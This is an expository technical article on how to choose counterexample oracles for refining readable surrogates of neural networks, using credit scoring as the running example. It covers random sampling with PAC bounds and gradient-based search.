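# Choosing the counterexample oracle for refining surrogates of neural networks

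## The refinement loop and what its oracle is asked

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that reproduces the behaviour of a more complicated one, usually a trained neural network, whose many numerical weights don't give a reader a usable explanation of its decisions. The surrogate may be a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a small automaton. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a user can reason about the surrogate directly instead of querying the network. This reasoning applies to the network only where the two models agree, and a first surrogate seldom agrees with its network everywhere. A refinement loop reduces the disagreement by using an oracle, which is any procedure that searches for inputs on which the two differ. When the oracle finds such an input, a learner corrects the surrogate and the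 search starts again.

Credit scoring is an everyday case. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, among other models, on records from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. They note that the European Union's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk application and requires documentation, transparency and human oversight. A loan officer cannot oversee a network by reading its weights, but can read a decision tree with eight leaves.

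Building the first tree takes a few lines of code. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about explanations, trains the network, collects its predicted label for every training record, and fits a decision tree of depth three to those labels instead of the true outcomes. The tree has to reproduce the network, including its mistakes, so if the network approves a loan that the borrower never repaid, the record enters the tree's training data as "approve".

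Suppose one leaf of the tree reads: debt-to-income ratio at most 20 per cent, annual income above $50,000, approve. An applicant with a ratio of 19 per cent and an income of $52,000 wants $38,000 over five years. The tree's label is "approve" and the network's is "reject". This application is a disagreement, and it becomes a counterexample when the oracle hands it to the learner, which might respond by splitting the leaf on loan amount. The whole loop has four steps:

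1. The learner labels the available data with the network's outputs and fits a surrogate.
2. The oracle searches for an input on which surrogate and network disagree.
3. If the search succeeds, the learner adds the input, with the network's label, to the data and corrects the surrogate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a search finds nothing or the budget runs out.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a variant in which the tree branches on whether hidden neurons are on or off, and a solver supplies the counterexamples. Relearning the tree with these counterexamples added to the data gives rules that no longer produce them, but the solver may have to run too many times if the tree needs many corrections. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies the same alternation, but uses the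 counterexamples to correct the network itself until it meets a specification.

Even a carefully grown tree can leave many counterexamples for the oracle to find. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree by querying the network as a black box. Each tree had at most 15 internal nodes. Fidelity, measured as the share of test examples on which tree and network agreed, ranged from 85.7 per cent for recognising DNA promoters to 95.9 per cent for Congressional voting records. On the DNA task, the tree and network disagreed on about one test example in seven.

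### Membership and equivalence queries

The theory behind the loop is older than its use on neural networks. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considered a learner that has to identify an unknown set using fixed types of query. In the credit case, the unknown set contains every application that the network approves. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given element belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole candidate set, such as all applications that the tree approves, and asks whether it equals the unknown set. If it doesn't, the reply includes an element that lies in one set and not in the other. Angluin put no condition on which such element is returned, so a successful learning method has to work with any of them.

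For a neural network the first query is nearly free. One forward pass, that is, one evaluation of the network on one input, gives the label. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied Angluin's scheme to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and answered membership queries in exactly this way. They judged the equivalence query "likely to be intractable" and approximated it. (Terms vary here. Craven and Shavlik use "oracle" for the routine that labels inputs with the network, which is a source of membership answers and not a search for counterexamples.)

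A forward pass gives information about only one input. An application form with 20 fields and ten possible entries in each allows 10^20 different applications, and a machine running a billion forward passes a second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. If some fields are continuous, there is no finite list to try.

There are cleverer methods than enumeration, but complexity theory limits what we can expect from them. The standard results concern networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether the outputs of two such networks ever differ by a tolerance ε or more is NP-complete. A proposed disagreement is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time in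 every case. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a single network has an input that meets given linear constraints on input and output. They pair that network with a second one, built from the same network plus an encoding of the constraints, so that the two outputs can differ by ε exactly when the hard problem has a solution. A fast general method for finding disagreements would therefore solve the hard problem too. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, extended the result to classifiers, where a disagreement is a difference in the predicted class.

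The kink in the ReLU function makes the problem hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if every unit passed its input on unchanged, the corresponding search for a single network would reduce to linear programming, for which fast algorithms exist. With ReLUs, each unit is either on or off, the network is linear only within one on/off pattern, and the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units. Depth also matters. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks are exactly equal takes polynomial time when both have one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

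These theorems compare two networks, but replacing one with a tree does not remove the hard part. Even with the smallest possible tree, a single leaf that approves everybody, the equivalence query is whether the network rejects any application. Answering it still means searching for an input to one network under constraints on its output, which is the kind of problem the proofs start from. However, these results concern the worst case, and a query on a particular credit network with a few dozen units may take only seconds.

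Refinement loops also depart from Angluin's assumption that the unknown set is one of the learner's possible hypotheses. A shallow tree with one-feature splits usually cannot match a network whose boundary runs diagonally through the input space. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* illustrates the gap with provably correct if-then rules extracted from a network that modelled a robot arm. The first 100 rules covered 47.8 per cent of the input space, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4 per cent. No finite number would cover it all, because the boundary between safe and unsafe arm positions is highly non-linear. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) keeps Angluin's assumption but relaxes the condition for stopping. The environment must accept a hypothesis that is exactly right, but it may also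 accept one that is merely good enough, and refinement loops for small surrogates nearly always end with a hypothesis that is merely good enough.

### What counts as a disagreement, and where

An equivalence query has a definite answer only once someone specifies which differences count and on which inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies a similar requirement to explanations in general, treating an explanation as a surrogate that depends on three choices: a distribution over queries, a class of admissible surrogates and a measure of discrepancy.

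Write *f* for the network, *g* for the surrogate and *D* for the search domain, the set of inputs in which disagreements count. For a classifier, let *f*ₖ(*x*) be the network's score for class *k*; its label is the class with the highest score. The disagreement query for labels is:

Is there an *x* in *D* such that label *f*(*x*) ≠ label *g*(*x*)?

For numerical outputs, such as an estimated probability of default, exact equality is too much to ask, and the query carries a tolerance ε:

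Is there an *x* in *D* such that |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| > ε?

Neither query can replace the other. Suppose a lender approves applications with a score above 0.50 and sets the tolerance ε to 0.05. If the network's score is 0.51 and the surrogate's is 0.49, the labels differ even though the scores are within the tolerance. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.60, the labels agree but the gap is seven times the tolerance. Teuber and colleagues (2024) also report classifiers that are equivalent within ε on a region but assign different classes there. A lender needs the label query if it only accepts or rejects applications, and the numerical query if it also sets interest rates by the score.

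The search domain influences the answer at least as much. The simplest choice is the whole input box, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature. Because the box leaves nothing out, it contains applications that nobody could submit, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The oracle may return such inputs round after round, and the learner then uses its limited number of leaves to fit them. The oracle will also rarely report that the whole box has no counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues observe that proving equal labels on large parts of the input space is typically impossible even for a network and its own pruned copy, since pruning invariably changes behaviour. Such a proof is much less likely for a network and a tree with eight leaves.

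Their remedy is to keep the large region but count only inputs on which the original network is confident, meaning that its softmax output, the score rescaled to behave like a probability, reaches a threshold δ for some class. With two classes, this is a simple condition on the raw scores. For a confidence of at least 90 per cent, one score must exceed the other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. For the credit tree, this would mean ignoring borderline applicants and looking for clear approvals and clear rejections that the tree gets wrong. The drawback is that the method relies on the network's confidence, which may be badly calibrated.

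Another choice is a ball around each data point, containing all inputs within a distance *r* of a real application. This suits a local surrogate, which *ReasonX* describes as learning from the neighbourhood of one instance and explaining only that instance. Balls also permit finer answers than yes or no. Teuber and colleagues, in 2021, described an existing solver-based method that finds the largest radius around a data point within which two networks still agree. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) compares a neural network with a random forest, a surrogate that combines several trees, around 100 test points. It sorts the points into those with no disagreement in the ball, those where the probability of disagreement is below 0.1, and the rest. However, searching only within balls misses any disagreement outside them. If no past applicant asked for more than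 $25,000, a search in small balls around past applications will not reach the one for $38,000, and the faulty leaf will go undetected. A small distance in feature space also may not be meaningful to a loan officer.

A domain of plausible inputs is meant to exclude nonsense without staying close to the records. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four kinds of constraint on tabular data, including credit-scoring data. Some features are immutable. Every feature has bounds. Each also has a type, so a loan term may be 36 or 60 months but not 47.3. Finally, features must be consistent with each other, so a monthly instalment has to fit the amount, rate and term. The paper combines these constraints with a ball because it studies small manipulations of real inputs, but the constraints also make sense without one. They make the search harder, because relations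 between features can be non-linear or even non-differentiable, and ordinary gradient methods then produce invalid records.

How much the search should hold fixed depends on what the surrogate is for. Niewzwaag and colleagues search only over features that applicants can change, because they want to know what a dishonest applicant might achieve. That domain would be too narrow for an auditor who reads the tree as a description of lending policy, because the tree could misstate the effect of an old default, and a search that keeps credit history at its recorded values might never show it. Enlarging the domain preserves every disagreement in the original domain, and a proof that the larger domain contains none also covers every smaller domain within it.

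### One search per leaf

When the surrogate is a decision tree, the disagreement query breaks into smaller pieces. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold, so the path from the root to a leaf amounts to a list of lower and upper limits, and the inputs that reach the leaf form a box. The boxes of different leaves do not overlap, and together they fill the input space. Inside a box the tree's output never changes. If leaf *i* has box *B*ᵢ and label *c*ᵢ, then tree and network disagree somewhere in *D* exactly when, for at least one leaf:

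There is an *x* in both *B*ᵢ and *D* such that label *f*(*x*) ≠ *c*ᵢ.

Each leaf's search uses only a set of input limits and one fixed label from the surrogate. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so one hard search over both models becomes at most eight searches over the network alone, which can run in parallel. A counterexample also identifies the leaf that needs another split, and a leaf that passes a complete search doesn't need to be searched again unless a later correction changes it. For a regression tree, where each leaf holds a number *v*, the oracle searches the leaf's box for an input where the network's output is above *v* + ε or below *v* − ε.

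Angluin also named these smaller questions. An "approve" leaf needs a subset query, a check that the box lies wholly inside the set of applications the network approves. A "reject" leaf needs a disjointness query, a check that the box and that set have no element in common.

Rule lists need slightly more care. The second rule applies only where the first did not, so its region is a box with a piece missing. That region can always be divided into a finite number of boxes, though a long list can produce many. TREPAN's trees raise a similar issue, because their nodes may test whether at least *m* out of *n* conditions hold. "Two of *a*, *b* and *c*" stands for three alternatives: *a* and *b*, *a* and *c*, or *b* and *c*. Craven and Shavlik did not allow a feature to appear in more than one such split along a path, since otherwise generating an input that reaches a node could require solving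 a difficult satisfiability problem. With a random forest, the number of regions multiplies. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes a method that goes through all feasible combinations of paths, one from each tree. Eight trees with eight leaves each have 8^8 combinations, or nearly 17 million, before the infeasible ones are excluded.

Researchers used both proof and sampling to answer the leaf question long before anyone spoke of counterexample oracles for surrogates. Thrun's method tries to prove rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is C". It assumes that some input in the box gets another class, then uses linear programming to narrow the possible range of every unit in the network. If the ranges become contradictory, no such input exists and the rule holds. Thrun suggested decision-tree learning as one source of rules to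 check. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN instead generates random inputs that satisfy the constraints on the path to a node and labels them with the network. It makes the node a leaf once the sample gives enough confidence that nearly all inputs reaching the node share a class. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, both parameters of this test were 0.05, so a leaf could pass even if up to one in twenty of the inputs reaching it belonged to another class.

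### Falsifiers and complete oracles

Boetius and colleagues define terms for this difference. Their definitions concern violations of a specification, but they apply to a leaf with little change. For a leaf with label *c*, the margin *m*(*x*) is the network's score for *c* minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the network assigns another label, so *x* is a disagreement. The question for the leaf is then whether the minimum of *m* over the box is negative. The margin at any input in the box is an upper bound on that minimum. A negative bound ends the search, but after a positive one the margin may still be negative elsewhere in the box.

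A falsifier is an oracle that uses such evaluations and is not guaranteed to reach the minimum. Any disagreement it finds can be confirmed by evaluating the network and the surrogate once each. If it finds none, there may still be one, although random sampling does allow a probabilistic statement. A complete oracle finds a disagreement in the search domain if there is one, so an empty result proves that the network and the surrogate agree there. Boetius and colleagues give projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along a gradient and returns to the permitted region after each, as an example of a falsifier. Their example of a complete method for ReLU networks is mixed integer linear programming. Some complete oracles stop at the first disagreement, while others continue to the most-violating one, where the margin is lowest, and this choice affects the later course of the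 loop.

When a falsifier finds no counterexamples, many may still exist, as experiments by Simonetto and colleagues show. They attacked five neural networks for credit scoring, looking for small, valid changes to an application that would alter the predicted class. An earlier gradient attack left the accuracy of all five unchanged, at between 66.4 and 69.5 per cent. An improved gradient attack, under the same constraints, reduced accuracy to 0.2 per cent on one network and to between 2.6 and 55.5 per cent on the others. These attacks searched for misclassifications rather than disagreements with a surrogate, but a search for disagreements can miss them in the same way.

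A complete solver that reaches its time limit without a result has proved nothing about the part of the domain it did not finish. Rounding can also cause errors, so Teuber and colleagues (2021) had an exact rational solver confirm at least once that a branch was infeasible before they discarded it. Some methods can prove agreement even though they are incomplete. Thrun's analysis treats the layers of weights one at a time, which makes its ranges wider than necessary, so it sometimes fails to confirm a correct rule. A proof from such a method is still valid, but a failed proof leaves the leaf undecided and supplies no counterexample.

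The choice of oracle depends on access to the network. A bank that rents its scoring model through a web interface sees only outputs, which rules out most oracles, however fast they are. The bank's supplier has the weights and can use all four main kinds. Random sampling draws inputs and compares the two models' labels. Gradient-based search uses the gradient of the margin to find inputs that reduce it. Coverage-guided fuzzing mutates known inputs and keeps the variants that trigger new internal behaviour in the network. SAT, SMT and MILP solvers encode the network and surrogate as logical or arithmetical constraints and look for a solution.

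| Oracle | Needs from the network | Needs from the surrogate | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Outputs only | Outputs only | Falsifier |
| Gradient-based search | Outputs and gradients with respect to the input | Leaf boxes with fixed labels, or a surrogate with gradients of its own | Falsifier |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Outputs and the activations of hidden units | Outputs only | Falsifier |
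| SAT, SMT and MILP solvers | Architecture and all weights, with activation functions that the solver can represent | A form that translates into constraints, such as a tree or rule list | Complete, if the solver is exact and runs to the end |

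## Random sampling

A bank that sees only the outputs of its scoring model can still search for disagreements by trying random applications. The oracle needs a probability distribution *P* over the search domain, a limit *m* on the number of draws, and a way to run both models. It works as follows:

1. Draw an input *x* from *P* and run the network and the surrogate on it.
2. If the outputs differ, return *x* as a counterexample and stop.
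3. Otherwise draw again. After *m* draws without a disagreement, stop and report that the search found none.

Angluin proposed random sampling as a practical substitute for the equivalence query, and noted that a 1976 method for learning grammars already had a similar feature. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which the substitute is weaker. First, it requires only a low rate of disagreement under a stated distribution, rather than agreement on every input. Second, since nobody can compute that rate exactly, it checks for agreement on a finite sample from the distribution instead.

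### The sample size for one test

Let *p* be the probability that a single draw from *P* is a disagreement, so that fidelity under *P* is 1 − *p*. The user chooses two numbers: ε, the highest disagreement rate that is acceptable, and δ, the highest acceptable chance of passing a surrogate whose rate is above ε. (These are the usual letters in learning theory. They have nothing to do with the output tolerance and the softmax threshold above.)

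If *p* is above ε, one draw misses the disagreements with probability 1 − *p*, which is less than 1 − ε. All *m* independent draws miss with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is at most e^(−ε*m*), which falls to δ when

*m* = (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 300 draws. A surrogate that passes is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where δ controls the "probably" and ε the "approximately". The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the network, though a larger network makes each draw slower.

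If δ is set for 95 per cent confidence, a surrogate with too many disagreements would pass at most one test in twenty. The probability that a surrogate which has just passed is good is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how often the learner produces bad ones.

### More draws in later rounds

A refinement loop gives the learner many chances to pass by luck. If 50 successive surrogates each have a disagreement rate just above 1 per cent, and each is tested on 300 draws, the chance that at least one passes is about 92 per cent.

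The remedy is to divide δ among the rounds. Round *i* gets δ/2^*i*, and since a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than one, the chance of a wrong pass in any round stays below δ. Putting δ/2^*i* into the formula for a single test gives

*m*ᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 369 draws in round 1, 993 in round 10 and 3,766 in round 50, growing by about 69 draws per round. Fifty rounds could use about 103,000 draws in total, but they usually use far fewer because the oracle stops at the first disagreement. If the surrogate and the network disagree on one input in seven, the search takes seven draws on average. A round that finds no disagreement always reaches its limit.

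If the user can fix the number of rounds in advance, dividing δ equally among them is simpler. With at most 50 rounds, each gets δ/50 and needs 691 draws. The growing schedule needs fewer draws than this in each of the first five rounds and more from the sixth onwards.

This substitution works for a wide range of learners. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, states the general result that if a learner can efficiently identify every member of a class exactly with membership and equivalence queries, then membership queries and random examples are enough to PAC-learn the class. However, sampling leads to an approximation of the target, whereas true equivalence queries lead to an exact copy (*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, 2025).

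Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the growing schedule to extract automata from a network that recognised balanced parentheses. They ran each setting five times:

| ε | δ | Mean draws in the last test | Mean time for the whole extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 1,899 | 3.1 s |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 20,093 | 6.0 s |
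| 0.00005 | 0.005 | 203,007 | 10.0 s |
| 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 295,111 | 12.2 s |

Making the tolerated disagreement rate ε a hundred times smaller multiplied the number of draws by 107. Making δ a hundred times smaller, which raises confidence, added only 45 per cent, because the number of draws depends on the logarithm of δ.

The oracle must draw new applications in every round. If it reused its 369 applications from round 1, the learner would already have corrected the tree on some of them, and passing would be weak evidence about other applications. Inputs that the learner chose for its membership queries can't replace these random draws either. Da Silva and Yovine (2026) explain in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* that earlier counterexamples influence which inputs a learner tries, so the share of disagreements among those inputs gives no PAC bound.

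### Surrogates that never pass cleanly

A test that allows no disagreements suits a learner that can eventually match the network, which a small decision tree often can't. If the best tree with eight leaves disagrees with the network on 3 per cent of applications, it passes the 369-draw test about once in 76,000 attempts, so the loop will run until the budget is gone. In that case, it is more useful to estimate the disagreement rate.

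Hoeffding's inequality answers it. If *n* independent draws give an observed disagreement rate, the probability that this differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

*n* = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 draws, while a single clean test requires 300. The larger sample estimates the true rate to within one percentage point, whether that rate is 1 per cent or 40. The clean test only rules out rates above 1 per cent, and if it fails, it supplies a counterexample but no useful estimate. Halving ε doubles the number of draws needed for the clean test and quadruples the number needed for the estimate.

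ε and δ are easy to mix up. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues' *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022) gives the sample size as log(2/γ)/(2ε²), where γ stands for δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, swapping the two values would give 1,060 draws instead of 18,445. The Hoeffding sample is larger than their algorithm needs, because the algorithm stops at the first counterexample. The bound for a test that finds no counterexample therefore applies, and 300 draws are enough at these settings.

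A compromise is to allow a fixed number of disagreements. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that does this while refining surrogates of recurrent networks and transformers. The surrogates are register automata, state machines that can store a few values from a sequence and compare later values with them. Each round drew 600 new sequences and rejected the surrogate if it disagreed with the network on more than 30. By the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, passing this test gives 95 per cent confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 10 per cent. The surrogate also had to pass a check of its stability under small changes to the input.

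A test that allows no disagreements could establish the same limit with 30 draws, but it would reject a surrogate with a true disagreement rate of 4 per cent about seven times in ten. The same surrogate would pass a test that allows 30 disagreements in 600 draws about nine times in ten, so the extra draws make good surrogates less likely to be rejected. In the experiments, the accepted surrogates agreed with their networks on at least 95.2 per cent of the validation samples, with a median of 99.6 per cent.

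The 95 per cent confidence applies to a single round, though, and the loop could run for ten. Adding up the ten 5 per cent chances of error leaves a guaranteed confidence of only 50 per cent for the whole loop. The remedy Hong and colleagues give is to divide the error probability by the number of rounds, which at their settings would take 1,060 draws a round. The extra draws would have added little to the running time, since learning took 92 per cent of it.

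When their loop reaches its limit on the size of the automaton, Mayr and colleagues instead count the disagreements left in the last test and calculate a weaker bound. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, three leftover disagreements raise the bound from 1 per cent to 5.4 per cent. Requesting a smaller ε doesn't help if the surrogate can't be that accurate. When they extracted automata from a network that modelled a cruise controller, the mean bound was 7.3 per cent for a requested ε of 1 per cent, and 22.7 per cent for a requested ε of 0.1 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, every run timed out.

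### Choosing the distribution

These guarantees hold only for the distribution *P* that the oracle samples from, so choosing *P* means deciding how much each disagreement matters.

A uniform distribution over the input box is the easiest to sample. The number of draws in each region is proportional to the region's share of the box's volume, which depends on the box's limits, and someone may have set those without much thought. If the permitted range for income runs from zero to $1 million, 95 per cent of uniform draws have an income above $50,000, whatever real applicants earn.

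Past applications are more realistic but limited in number. Applications already used to fit the tree are not new draws, so the bank has to hold some back, and a long loop may need thousands. Repeated draws from the same 5,000 held-back records support a conclusion only about those records, which the bank could reach with certainty by running both models on all of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes various alternatives between fidelity on a finite set of points and fidelity over the entire feature space.

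One such alternative, common in work on local surrogates, is to perturb real records by changing some of their fields at random. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity on perturbed samples around a chosen test instance, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses 50,000 synthetic samples within a fixed radius. Both report a summary of the differences between the two models' outputs, which can hide serious disagreements. A root-mean-square error of 0.02 over 50,000 samples could come from a gap of 0.02 on every sample, or from perfect agreement on all but 20 samples, where one model gives a probability of zero and the other a probability of one. An oracle that draws such samples should keep the inputs with the largest gaps, since the learner can use them as counterexamples.

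The bank could also fit a generative model to its records and draw unlimited new applications from it. A good generator preserves relations between fields, such as loan amount and monthly instalment, but its errors carry over into the guarantee. If it never produces a five-year loan above $25,000, no number of draws will test the tree on one.

For sequences, *P* also determines length. Khmelnitsky and colleagues stop each random word with a fixed probability *q* at every step, so words average (1/*q*) − 1 letters. With *q* = 0.1, the average is nine letters and only 0.5 per cent of words have 50 or more. A surrogate that is wrong on all of these long words could still satisfy ε = 0.01. Lowering *q* to 0.02 raises their share to 36 per cent, but the network then has to process longer words on average.

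A guarantee for one distribution sometimes carries over to another in a weaker form. If real applications fall into any region at most *c* times as often as the oracle's draws do, the disagreement rate on real applications is at most *c* times ε. For *c* = 20, a guarantee of 1 per cent becomes 20 per cent. If real applications include some that *P* never produces, no such *c* exists and the guarantee does not carry over.

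An experiment by da Silva and Yovine shows how many disagreements can lie outside the tested inputs. They extracted a grammar from a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. An earlier method had searched the internal states of recurrent networks for counterexamples. They used random sampling instead, which needs only the accept-or-reject output. In one version, the learner recorded every unbalanced string as rejected without running the transformer, and the resulting grammar was exactly that of balanced brackets. When they ran the transformer on the 78 unbalanced strings the learner had queried, it accepted 33. Each accepted string is a real disagreement with the grammar, but 33 in 78 does not estimate a general error rate, because the learner selected the strings.

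### Which disagreements sampling finds

Sampling finds disagreements in proportion to their frequency under *P*. If one faulty leaf causes disagreements on 4 per cent of applications and another on 0.04 per cent, the first counterexample comes from the more common fault 99 times in 100. This order suits a small tree because the learner uses its limited leaves to correct errors that affect many applicants. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) shows that randomly chosen counterexamples can also reduce the number of rounds.

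The search slows down as the surrogate improves. At a disagreement rate of 0.1 per cent, finding a counterexample takes 1,000 draws on average. If applications like the one for $38,000 over five years make up one in 10,000, and the tree is wrong only on these, the 369 draws of round 1 have a 3.6 per cent chance of including one, and the 3,766 draws of round 50 have a 31 per cent chance. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about 30,000 draws.

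Disagreements that depend on an exact combination of values are even harder to find. If six fields with ten possible entries each must all have particular values, a uniform draw has a one in a million chance of meeting the condition. Angluin gives an extreme case in which the unknown set contains a single string of *n* bits. A learner that has never drawn this string may propose a set containing only some other string it hasn't seen. This satisfies the PAC criterion because both strings are rare, even though the two sets have no element in common. Exact identification could take 2^*n* − 1 equivalence queries.

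When the surrogate is a tree, sampling each leaf separately tests rare groups more thoroughly. A leaf that receives 2 per cent of applications gets about six of the 300 draws in an ordinary test. With eight leaves and an error probability of δ/8 for each, 508 draws per leaf, or 4,064 in all, bound the disagreement rate at 1 per cent inside every leaf instead of on average. The oracle must draw inputs that reach a chosen leaf, which is simple for a uniform distribution over a box and harder for real records.

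Random sampling is the natural choice when only outputs are available, when the surrogate is still poor enough for a few dozen draws to reveal its errors, or when the user wants to estimate its fidelity on a known population. It is a poor choice for an auditor who needs to know how the network treats a small group. If a group makes up 0.1 per cent of applicants, a surrogate tree can disagree with the network on every one of them and still have an overall disagreement rate far below 1 per cent.

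## Gradient-based search

A gradient-based oracle uses the network's margin to choose its next input. The gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the features alter the margin fastest, and the oracle follows it to reduce the margin until the network's label changes or the search stalls. Random sampling ignores the margin. If the network approves one application by a wide margin and another narrowly, both count as agreements and neither affects the next draw.

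For a leaf with label *c*, the oracle looks for an input where the margin *m*(*x*), the network's lead for *c*, is negative:

minimise *m*(*x*) over all *x* in both *B*ᵢ and *D*.

With more than two classes, the oracle can also run a separate search for each class *j* other than *c* to raise *f*ⱼ(*x*) − *f*_c(*x*). A regression leaf needs two searches, one to raise the network's output and one to lower it.

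If the surrogate has gradients, as a linear model does, the oracle needs no boxes and can increase |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| directly, using the gradients of both models. To find label disagreements in a two-class problem, it can increase the smaller of *f*ⱼ(*x*) − *f*_c(*x*) and *g*_c(*x*) − *g*ⱼ(*x*), which is positive only where the network scores *j* above *c* and the surrogate scores *c* above *j*.

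### From a starting point to a counterexample

Projected gradient descent (PGD) on one leaf works as follows:

1. Choose a starting input in the leaf's box, either at random or from past applications.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at the current input.
3. Take a small step against the gradient, then return any feature that has left the box to the nearest permitted value.
4. Run the network and the surrogate on the new input. If their labels differ, return it as a counterexample.
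5. After a fixed number of steps without a disagreement, restart from a new input. After a fixed number of starts, stop and report that the search found none.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ − α sign ∇*m*(*x*ₜ)),

where α is the step size and Π is the return to the permitted region. The sign function keeps only the direction for each feature, so all features move by the same amount. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use this form. Other versions keep the gradient as it is or divide it by its length.

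The credit tree has a leaf that approves applicants with a debt-to-income ratio of at most 20 per cent and an income above $50,000. Suppose that in this leaf the ratio runs from 0 to 20 per cent, income from $50,000 to $150,000 and the loan amount from 0 to $40,000. The oracle rescales each range to run from 0 to 1 and sets α to 0.05. It starts from a five-year loan of $12,000 to an applicant with an income of $80,000 and a ratio of 12 per cent. If larger loans, lower incomes and higher ratios all reduce the margin, each step adds $2,000 to the loan, subtracts $5,000 from the income and adds one point to the ratio. Income reaches the edge of the box after six steps and the ratio after eight, and the projection holds them there. After 13 steps the loan is $38,000, and if the network rejects that application, it is a counterexample. Random sampling needed about 30,000 draws to find this fault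 reliably.

This case is favourable because the margin falls along the whole path. It also depends on the rescaling, since a step of 0.05 in the original units would change the income by only five cents.

For a feature with only a few permitted values, such as the loan term, the oracle can run a separate search for each value, one for 36-month loans and another for 60-month loans. It can also let the term vary freely and round it at the end, but rounding may undo the disagreement, so the final check has to use the rounded input.

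Hu and colleagues test every input along the search path, not just the last. They take 60 steps of 0.04 on features that run from −1 to 1, enough for a feature to cross its whole range. Each step needs a forward pass and a gradient computation that takes roughly twice as long, so 100 starts of 60 steps take about as long as 18,000 random draws.

### Surrogates without gradients

A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf and jumps at the thresholds, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) lists decision trees and random forests among the models on which gradient-based attacks fail. Searching leaf by leaf avoids this problem because only the network then needs a gradient, but it is too slow for a forest with millions of regions.

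The oracle can search a smoothed copy of the forest instead. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) replaces each split threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. The test "income above $50,000" then gives a value that rises gradually from near 0 well below the threshold to 0.5 at the threshold and near 1 well above it. A steep sigmoid copies the tree closely but is almost flat away from the threshold, which leaves the search little gradient to follow. If income is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an applicant 0.05 above the threshold gets 0.62 with a steepness of 10 and 0.993 with a steepness of 100, while the original tree gives 1. With either steepness, the oracle must check any disagreement it finds against the original forest, since some exist only in the smoothed copy.

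Sometimes the network's gradient is missing too, as for the bank that sees only outputs. If the outputs include scores, the oracle can estimate the gradient. Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026), in *ZOPGA-KD*, do this by moving the input a small distance σ in each of *q* random directions *u*ᵢ and recording how the objective *J* changes:

estimated gradient = (1/*q*) Σᵢ [(*J*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − *J*(*x*))/σ] *u*ᵢ.

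Each step takes *q* + 1 evaluations of the network. With *q* = 20 directions and 60 steps, one start takes 1,260 evaluations. Images have far more features than application forms, so Mukherjee and colleagues draw coarse random patterns and enlarge them to full size. A 4 × 4-pixel colour pattern has only 48 values to vary.

Their method searches for images that the network confidently places in a chosen class. Within a leaf, the same search finds disagreements if the chosen class differs from the leaf's label. The search is much harder when the network returns only labels, because a small change to the image usually leaves the label unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a figure of 4 billion queries for an earlier method that used only labels.

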